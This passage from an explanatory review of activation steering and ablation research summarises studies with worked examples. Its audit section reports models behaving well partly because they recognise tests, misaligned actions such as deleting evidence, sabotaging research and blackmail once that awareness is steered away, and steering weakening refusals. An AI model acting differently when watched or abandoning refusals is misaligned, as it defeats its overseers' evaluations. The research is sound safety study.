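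Part of the correlation is trivial, since concepts that the lens never gets right can hardly be steered. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. It also depends on the concepts being similar. The 24 concepts all had two possible answers and similar prompts, and in a more varied collection the correlation was only 0.18. Some exceptions lack a good explanation. The lens was right half the time on gender, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 0.01. Billa says the probability was already around 0.4, but that left plenty of room for it to rise. Every answer in the main experiments is also a single token, so a team steering for something like formality would have to test whether the method works there.

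### Whether a prompt would do better

A team may not need to touch the activations at all. AxBench, the benchmark on which ordinary methods often beat interpretability methods, asks a model to follow an instruction while working in a chosen concept. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

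3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, rather than the ordinary average of 1.5, so a method can't make up for irrelevant answers by forcing in the concept. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, summarises AxBench as finding that prompting generally outperforms the alternatives, including steering and fine-tuning. But when *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran prompting on Gemma-2-9B, it scored only 1.079 out of 2.

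More recent steering methods have caught up or moved ahead. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which imitates a prompt's effect on the activations, beat prompting and several versions of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. On the smaller of two models, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant than those from prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features can also outperform simple baselines when the steering strength is chosen separately for each feature. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), an adapter that learns a shift in the activations scored 0.867 over 500 concepts, slightly below LoRA at 0.914. These two scores can be compared with each other but not with the 1.079, because the answers were half as long as the benchmark's usual ones and responded to different instructions.

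AxBench also covers only some of what a team might want from steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts come from SAE features, which are often very narrow, and that its prompts weren't designed to test particular concepts. A method that is good at making a model mention bridges may be no good at making it more cautious. Still, prompting is the right baseline, particularly for a team with an unstable explanation, because a prompt doesn't depend on any explanation of the model's internals.

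### A good probe and a poor correction

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could make a model act on information that a probe could already read. The test used 400 short medical cases, of which 144 described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its layer-23 activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case. These two percentages measure different things, so the 53-point gap that the paper reports between knowledge and behaviour doesn't mean much.

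The researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on flagged ones. At a strength of 1, it corrected 5 of the 79 misses and spoiled 5 of the 65 correct answers, while a random vector corrected 7 and spoiled 7. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and spoiled 4, but they ran out of computing time before trying a random vector at that strength. At a strength of 5, their vector corrected 10 more answers than it spoiled, while a random vector spoiled more than it corrected, so the direction probably matters.

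The other methods did worse. Setting 20 hazard-related SAE features to their average levels on flagged cases changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the SAE may have been poor, since it was trained on only 62,662 tokens. In a different model with labelled medical concepts built in, suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Suppressing random concepts had about the same effect.

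Qwen probably missed fewer than 79 hazards. A program searched each answer for keywords to decide whether it flagged a hazard, and overlooked some advice worded in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. A better program put Qwen's detection rate at 73%, which would mean that about 40 of the 79 answers counted as misses were correct. Basu and colleagues say that this doesn't bias their results because the same program judged the steered and unsteered answers. But they also used its verdicts to make the vector, so the vector may partly reflect a style of wording, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording. Both counts also cover only the hazards. A vector that made the model call everything an emergency would correct every miss without spoiling any correct answer about a hazard, so a clinic would also need to know how many false alarms the vector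 caused among the 256 harmless cases.

Despite these problems, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a property that is easy to read is also easy to change. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. The probe would then only need to be accurate on the cases it monitors, even if nobody knows how the model uses the information.

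### Changing an answer or changing what the model works from

When steering changes a model's answer, it may have changed a value the model computes with, or it may only have made the new answer more likely. Suppose a model has a running total of 5 and reads "add 2". A researcher edits the model's internal state to change the total to 8, and the model writes 10. To find out why, the researcher can repeat the edit with the instruction "subtract 1". The model will write 7 if it computes with the edited total, but 10 again if the edit only makes "10" more likely.

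Editing a model's activations can change what it computes from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a Qwen model to track the state of an abstract puzzle and write down the state after each move. They then edited the activations behind one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the move, the result changed with it.

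Ordinary steering seems to work differently. Shih and colleagues had Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, either correct or with the answers shuffled, so that *dog* might be paired with *gato*. They steered the models on the shuffled prompts with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each intervention's effect on the model's preference for the right answer as a share of the reference effect.

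| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at every layer from the chosen one on | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add other vectors of the usual strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

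The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking the vector to that typical length removed almost all of its effect, and so did replacing it with the correct activation. The full-sized vector therefore doesn't put the steered layer into the state it is normally in when the model does the task.

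The vectors in the last row test whether the direction matters. In Llama, only the intended vector had much effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, and only the random vector was clearly weaker. Someone who had tested only the intended vector might easily have reported finding Qwen's representation of the past tense.

Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they edited only the last position in the prompt. The model could keep the task information at other positions or spread it over several layers. The vector did shift the model towards the right answers, so their results don't count against using it as a tool, but they do make its other effects harder to predict. Scaling the vector to dozens of times the natural difference may push the activation far from anything that occurs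 in ordinary use, in which case observations of ordinary use are little help in predicting the result. The approximation in Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof may also fail at that scale, so vectors that are interchangeable at low strength may not be at the strength a team needs.

### Steering in a pre-release audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes the audit in which steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong in its own interest, such as deleting evidence. The unsteered model did nothing wrong, but its responses to more than 80% of the scenarios included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would behave as well without that suspicion.

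Anthropic's researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were each the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Braun needed about 150 pairs to get a stable vector for most behaviours in Llama 2, so there is little reason to think that other wordings would have produced the same directions.

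All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% or 9% of the scenarios, but for most vectors the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. The steered model took one or a few bad actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and none in a test about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also noted that the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios without steering.

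Pushing a model hard enough in any direction might make it misbehave. To check this, Anthropic also subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of testing less than subtracting the chosen features did, and it caused no misaligned actions. The result is useful evidence, but the sample is small. If a quarter of all features would cause some misaligned actions, ten random ones would include none of these about 6% of the time. Anthropic didn't scale the four vectors from contrasting prompts to that length, so the random features are a poor comparison for those vectors.

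Anthropic acknowledges that the controls also don't rule out a vector that combines recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting such a vector would make the model behave worse without revealing how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompts behind the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour. It also says that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, since in one example the steered model deleted files without discussing whether it should.

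The 14 vectors gave different rates of misbehaviour, so an auditor can't treat any one of them as the rate after release. Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* did this with a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. A steering vector made the model act during evaluations as it would in real use. This is direct evidence that such steering can reveal behaviour a test would otherwise hide, although a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to uncover than one that arose by itself.

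Anthropic used the method again on Claude Opus 4.6. The post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, which quotes that model's system card, raises the worry that a model may detect the steering, and that nobody can then tell whether the detection affected its behaviour.

The choice of controls may be a bigger problem. According to the news site gentic.news, a replication on the open model GLM-5 found that vectors about unrelated subjects, such as the placement of shelves, changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario as much as vectors about evaluation did. An auditor could make several dozen control vectors from unrelated pairs of prompts, scale them to the same length, and check whether the evaluation vector's effect stands out from theirs. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned that steering can easily upset the model's good behaviour, but not how the model acts when it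 doesn't suspect a test.

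## Side effects of steering and attempts to predict them

If steering with a vector for the placement of shelves can change how often a model blackmails someone, steering with a vector for formality or honesty may also change behaviours other than the one it is named for. This can happen because two behaviours share a direction in the activations, because the steering is too strong, or because it creates activations that the model never normally produces.

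### How one vector changes several behaviours

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and the model refuses more readily when the first entry is higher. The refusal direction r is then (1, 0). To make the tone friendlier, a team adds a vector v = (−3, 4), which raises the second entry. This changes the activation (2, 1) to (−1, 5). The tone becomes friendlier, but the refusal score, which is the activation's dot product with r, falls from 2 to −1.

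The part of v that lies along r is its projection onto r. Because r has length 1, the projection is

(v · r) r = −3 × (1, 0) = (−3, 0)

Subtracting the projection from v leaves (0, 4), and adding this to (2, 1) gives (2, 5). The tone improves as much as before, and the refusal score stays at 2.

This correction works only if the team has the right refusal direction. Suppose the later layers actually compute refusal along (0.6, −0.8). The original vector lowers the refusal score by 5, and the corrected vector (0, 4) still lowers it by 3.2.

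A strong vector can also do damage along directions it doesn't contain. Each attention or MLP block rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length before using it. Adding (10, 0) to the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (13, 4). Rescaling that to length 5 gives about (4.8, 1.5). The second entry drops from 4 to about 1.5 even though the vector had a zero there. An activation this far from the usual range may also be unlike those the later layers were trained on, so they may not process it sensibly.

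### How common side effects are

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how 67 behaviours affect one another in three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The behaviours range from using analogies to refusing borderline requests. The researchers found working vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours in each model and applied each vector at five strengths that kept the text coherent. Another language model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

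Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors made the answers either more elaborate or more terse.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered.

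All of these figures depend on the language model used as the judge. A second language model's scores agreed closely with the judge's. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the study's standard for only four. The study is therefore better evidence that side effects are common than of how large any particular one is.

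### Weaker refusals

One of the more important side effects of steering is a change in how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of which is explicitly about refusal. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests produced an unsafe answer. On plain requests, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreaks, the rate rose by as much as 57 points for some vectors and fell by as much as 50 for others.

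Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them safer. But one vector that strengthened refusal also sharply increased the share of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector for a narrow fault would affect unrelated answers. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models this way, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences in their activations. They then added the resulting vector to the original model.

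Before steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests. Steering with the vector raised the rate to 23% on one benchmark and 35% on the other, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's rates. The rate rose in all six models the researchers tested, to between 11% and 62%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself explain the result.

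The fault clearly spread beyond code, but exactly what spread is less clear. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusal would produce similar results. In the earlier fine-tuning work, models could still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions, which suggests a broader change than weakened refusal.

The harm also depended heavily on steering strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37% at 2.5, 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at 5 were coherent, so a team that tracked only harmful answers could easily mistake incoherence for safety.

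### How far steering can go before abilities fall

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strongest steering that leaves a model's abilities intact. Raj steered seven behaviours both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj picked the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The losses had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

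Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 points on new ones. Abilities were preserved less reliably. With a 1-point budget, 24 of the 56 cases had a usable strength, and only 9 of those kept both the effect and the abilities on new questions. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 kept both, and with a 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did.

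The result for the 1-point budget probably makes steering look worse than it is. Suppose a vector changes 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question test and helps as often as it hurts. Chance alone would still typically put the pessimistic estimate more than a point below zero, so a vector that does no harm on average would fail. Raj acknowledges that this may explain some of the failures.

Settings that stay within the budget on three tests can also exceed it on a fourth. The settings chosen for the 3-point budget lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by an average of 10 points, though there were only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering effects on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to written answers. For example, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both increased hallucination, from 1.86 to about 2.08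 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Does overlap with refusal predict the harm?

If shared directions cause the loss of safety, a team might be able to spot a dangerous vector by comparing it with the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that this worked in five of their six models. They took the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to that direction with how quickly the rate of unsafe answers rose as they increased the steering strength. In the five models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, meaning that vectors pointing away from refusal made the model less safe. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. These figures come from the type of jailbreak with the clearest effect, and the p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model.

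Ong and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not predict increased refusal. Across 46 to 51 vectors per model, the correlation between overlap and the change in refusal was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.22, and the confidence intervals exclude values above 0.19.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Li and colleagues got their clearest results under jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests without jailbreaks. A vector might have little effect when a model would reliably refuse, but make it comply when a jailbreak has already weakened the refusal. Most of Ong and colleagues' vectors were also for everyday qualities such as concision. Their refusal direction seems to come from prompts that encourage or discourage refusal, so it may differ from the one Li and colleagues used.

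Raj compared pairs of behaviours more generally, using 1,176 measurements. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When signs were ignored, the size of the similarity barely predicted the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.04. A vector that points strongly away from refusal is therefore suspect, but a small similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

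### Removing the harmful part

Li and colleagues also tried the correction from the two-entry example, subtracting each vector's projection onto the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, the average change under one type of jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

A direction can be a good indicator of harm without being its main cause. This may be why overlap accounts for at least 85% of the differences between vectors in five models, yet removing it undoes only about a fifth of the effect. In the example, removing (1, 0) undid only 36% of the harm because the later layers used (0.6, −0.8). Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

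Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. Their method, CAST, searches for a unit vector b and replaces the steering vector v with

v* = v − (b · v) b

The search aims to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered model to begin a refusal on harmful requests. The output on prompts about the intended behaviour must also stay close to what the original vector produces, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. Whenever the search violates one of these constraints, the method gives that constraint more weight.

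Li and Kasneci tested three behaviours in three models, with plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had not used in the search. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers, with the worst combination of behaviour and request type in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
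| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the average increase in Qwen 14B, but only about 15% in Qwen 7B and Llama. Removing the learned direction undid all of it in both Qwen models and 93% in Llama. The intended effect was about 105% of its original size in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. False refusals barely changed on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they rose by up to 4 points compared with the original vector, but were never more than about 3 points above the unsteered rate.

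Li and Kasneci conclude that the original vectors contain a separable part that damages safety. The results don't establish this, because subtracting a projection can also add something new. If v is (2, 0) and b is (0.71, 0.71), then v* is (1, −1), whose second entry is no longer zero. If a lower second entry makes the model refuse more, CAST could find this b and improve safety without removing anything harmful. That would also explain why the corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The training objective rewards this extra refusal. For a team that wants a safer vector, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, provided that the vector does well on new tests.

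### Steering during training

Another approach is to steer the model during training and stop before anyone uses it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this in July 2025 along with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. In *Shifting the Gradient*, a 2026 study of defensive training that follows their method, a model answers each question twice, once under an instruction such as "You are an evil assistant" and once under a neutral one. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the trait is strong in the first answer and weak in the second. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers.

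If a team has to fine-tune a model on data that might give it a bad trait, it can add the persona vector for that trait during training. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights. The team removes the vector before release.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) measured the side effects of steering during training. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised the trait's rate from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering during training kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. For comparison, steering the original models against each trait at run time reduced the trait to below 6% and mostly kept coherence above 89%, but coherence fell to 40% when the target was hallucination in Llama. The comparison can't show which method is better, because the run-time test used models that had never learned the trait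 from the fine-tuning data.

Training with the vector improved most of the safety results, but not sycophancy in Llama. Each result comes from a single run, so another seed might give different results. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two combined persona vectors can work against each other when both traits can be steered, but not when the model shows one of them by default. It warns against treating a persona vector as a slider for a single trait.

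### Forecasting side effects without steering

Testing every vector for every side effect is expensive. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered answers per model to measure theirs, so they also tried to forecast the effects from at most about 2,000 ordinary answers. They first trained a probe r for each behaviour at a layer after the steered one. They then trained a linear map W to predict the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

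(Wv) · r

For example, suppose v is (1, 0), W turns it into (1, −2), and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). The dot product of v and the probe is 0, which would suggest no effect on refusal. The forecast is the dot product of Wv and the probe, which is −2, because it accounts for what happens between the two layers.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But plain cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time, and in a like-for-like comparison the new method's advantage over it was not statistically clear in any model. The new method ranked each vector's side effects better than cosine similarity did, and it also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

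When the forecasting method flagged a tenth of the possible side effects, it missed most of the big ones, catching only 18% to 23% of the effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth. When it flagged half of the possible effects, it caught 62% to 69% of that largest tenth, compared with 50% for a random half. A team could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but it shouldn't skip a test because the method didn't flag anything.

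### A small trial dose

Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared two ways to predict what a vector will do at full strength. One is static localisation, which describes how the model represents a fact, without intervening on the model. The other is to apply the vector weakly and measure what changes.

They built 3,000 records from public question sets, and each record has a right answer and a wrong one. They derived the steering vector from statements of the two answers and tested its effects on ten separate prompts, with three about the same fact, three about related facts and four about general knowledge. In one record, the fact is how long some carbon nuclei take to lose a certain amount of polarisation. A related prompt is about another property of the same nuclei, and a general one is about the name of Newton's first law.

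For each prompt, the researchers measured the model's preference for the right answer,

m = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

and how much steering changed it. They used random vectors to set thresholds for what counts as an effect. A strength is "clean" if it changes m enough on the target fact, in the intended direction, without lowering it too much on the other prompts.

The trial dose had a strength of 0.1, in both directions. The researchers used it to predict the results at 0.25 and 0.5, including whether the vector would move the target, damage related knowledge or have a clean strength. They gave a classifier different sets of information and tested it on records it hadn't seen. With only the unsteered preferences and basic details such as the layer and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.686, where 0.5 is chance. Adding static localisation raised this to 0.688, while adding the trial dose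 results instead raised it to 0.848. Across all their models and ways of splitting the data, static localisation added an average of 0.002 and the trial dose results added 0.177.

The static information included how cleanly a direction separates right statements from wrong ones and how well directions agree with one another. Agreement between directions is close to a measure of stability, so in this experiment a team that waited for a more stable explanation would probably have learned much less about the side effects than a team that ran two quick trials of the vector. Static localisation was still useful because it supplied the directions to try.

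Jing and colleagues also used the trial doses to choose a strength for each vector, or to leave the model alone. On 100 new records, this method left the model alone in about 40% to 45% of cases. Compared with a fixed strength, it reduced damage to related knowledge from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when lowering the preference for the right answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when raising it. It needed fewer than three evaluations per case, compared with 26 for a full scan. However, it was clearly better than not steering, on the researchers' combined measure of benefit and damage, only when the aim was to lower the preference.

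The steering was weak. In the main experiment, the best type of vector had a clean strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random vectors. Steering sometimes changed the model's written answers but didn't reliably correct wrong ones. The trial measurements also poorly predicted the effects of editing weights with ROME.

A more basic limit is that the trial and the full-strength test used the same ten prompts for each record. The experiment shows that a small effect on a prompt predicts a larger one on that prompt, but it didn't test whether small effects predict what happens on other prompts. If the team with the dose edit used a steering vector instead, a trial in English wouldn't reveal a failure in another language.

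A trial at low strength can also miss harm that appears suddenly at higher strengths. In Cao and colleagues' test, 1 of 313 answers was both harmful and coherent at a strength of 1, compared with 117 at 2.5. Jing and colleagues measured probabilities, which can shift well before the answer changes. A team worried about refusals could likewise track the probability that the model starts to refuse while raising the strength in small steps.

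## Ablation, backup pathways and misleading success

Standard ablation has no strength setting that a team could raise in small steps. But the team still has to choose what replaces the removed part, and that choice can change the result as much as a strength setting would.

### What goes in place of the missing part

Suppose one part of a model outputs the vector a(x) on prompt x. The three usual replacements are zeros, the part's average output over n prompts, and its output on some other prompt x′. Researchers call these zero, mean and resample ablation:

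zero: ã = 0

mean: ã = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ)

resample: ã = a(x′)

Directional projection removes only what an activation h has along one direction v, where v has length 1:

h̃ = h − (v · h) v

For example, suppose a part outputs (4, 3) on half of all prompts and (4, −1) on the other half, and the later layers add the two entries to get the score for some answer. On a prompt from the first half, the score is 7. The table shows the score on that prompt after each kind of ablation.

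| Ablation | New output | Score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| Mean | (4, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Resample from the first half | (4, 3) | 7 | 0 |
| Resample from the second half | (4, −1) | 3 | 4 |
| Projection along (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 3 |

Zero ablation makes the part look most important because it also removes the 4, which is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps the 4 and measures only how much this prompt differs from the average. Resampling gives the same answer as mean ablation on average here, but a single draw can give a very different result.

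Each of these measurements is correct, but a team has to deploy the version it tested. If it measures a drop of 2 with mean ablation and then makes the ablation permanent by zeroing the weights, the score will fall by 7. The part also never outputs (0, 0), (4, 1) or (4, 0) on a real prompt, so later layers that do more than add two numbers could respond to these outputs unexpectedly.

### When other parts make up for the loss

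The effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the model responds. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

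For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call the increased contribution of later attention layers the Hydra effect, and the general phenomenon is known as self-repair.

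If a layer adds 5 to a score and the rest of the model restores 70% of the loss, ablating the layer lowers the score by only 1.5. A team that measured only this total effect might dismiss the layer as unimportant, while one that measured only the direct effect of 5 would correctly identify the layer but expect ablation to lower the score much more than it does.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so its self-repair must have another cause. Researchers had suspected dropout when they saw similar backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues also don't know whether the later layers restore only the final score or also the information that the ablated layer would have passed on. This matters to a team ablating a layer to remove a dangerous ability, because the ability might survive in the backups, and the team would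 then have to find and ablate those too.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, layers tend to partly cancel the previous layer's update. When the researchers doubled one layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes wrote in the removed direction instead.

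The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A push of 3 could become nearly 0 or about 4.5 one layer later, depending on its direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs large vectors. They haven't tested this explanation, but they propose using their measurements to choose directions that the next layer leaves unchanged.

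### Wrong signs in mathematics

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether finding where a model makes an error is enough to fix it. They had five open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, calculate 4×4 determinants and integrate by parts. The models sometimes did all the arithmetic correctly but wrote one wrong plus or minus sign. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, got 323 instead of 83 because of a single minus sign.

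The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure the lead of the sign the model went on to write over the other sign. Among errors with a clear lead at the end, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. The researchers then calculated how much each MLP contributed directly to the lead and picked out a few late layers in each model.

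Correct signs peaked just as late, except for Gemma's determinants. The researchers had therefore found where the models write signs, but the errors may begin elsewhere.

Removing the sign direction from any single layer did almost nothing, except in the last layers of Llama. Removing it from five layers at once greatly reduced the wrong sign's lead in Llama and, on determinants, in Qwen. Each reduction was larger than any that 40 random sets of five layers produced. In Mistral and Phi-4, removing it from five layers had almost no effect.

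The researchers also steered the model by subtracting the sign direction at these layers, at up to three times its basic strength. The table shows how many minus signs this changed to plus signs at the highest strength.

| Model | Wrong solutions: determinants | Wrong solutions: integration | Correct solutions: determinants | Correct solutions: integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
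| Mistral | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

Steering changed many signs in four of the models and almost none in Phi-4. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 sign in 923, so the choice of direction mattered. Ablation had failed on Mistral, but the model was easy to steer, so a failed ablation doesn't mean that steering will fail.

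But the direction seems to represent "minus" rather than "wrong". On determinants, steering corrected 33 signs in Llama's wrong solutions but spoiled 131 of the 138 minus signs in its correct ones. The balance would probably be even worse in ordinary use, where correct signs should greatly outnumber wrong ones. So even where steering had high efficacy, its specificity was far too low to make it a useful repair.

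Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between localisation and control to four properties:

- **Redundancy:** several layers write the sign, so the others can compensate when an intervention misses some of them.
- **Opposition:** in Qwen, some layers push towards minus whatever the right answer is, while another pushes back when the answer is plus. Steering doesn't touch the layer that pushes back.
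- **Type of mechanism:** some layers always push the same sign ("stamps"), while others strengthen whichever sign is already ahead ("amplifiers"). The researchers say that stamps give way to steering and amplifiers resist it.
- **Difference between wrong and correct answers:** they say that the same direction moves wrong answers more than correct ones.

Redundancy has the best support. In Phi-4, about 15 layers together write the sign, and mean ablation of the 15 that contributed most reduced the lead by only 1.34. The typical lead was 17.8, or odds of about 54 million to one, which would be hard to overturn even without any backups. Mean ablation may also partly explain the result, because it preserves any contribution that a layer makes on every prompt.

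The other explanations are weaker. Llama has the clearest amplifier and is among the easiest models to steer, while Qwen has the clearest stamps and is harder to steer. The third property predicts the opposite. On determinants, steering flipped minus signs more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones in every model except Phi-4. The fourth property might still hold for the size of the change in score, but it doesn't help someone who wants to fix errors without spoiling correct answers.

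Before testing on new problems, Agarwal and colleagues recorded 29 predictions, including that Phi-4 would barely respond, and 23 were right. Their results are good evidence that a team can know roughly where a model makes a decision and still be unable to change the decision there.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

An intervention can also succeed although the localisation is wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies its input. On input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

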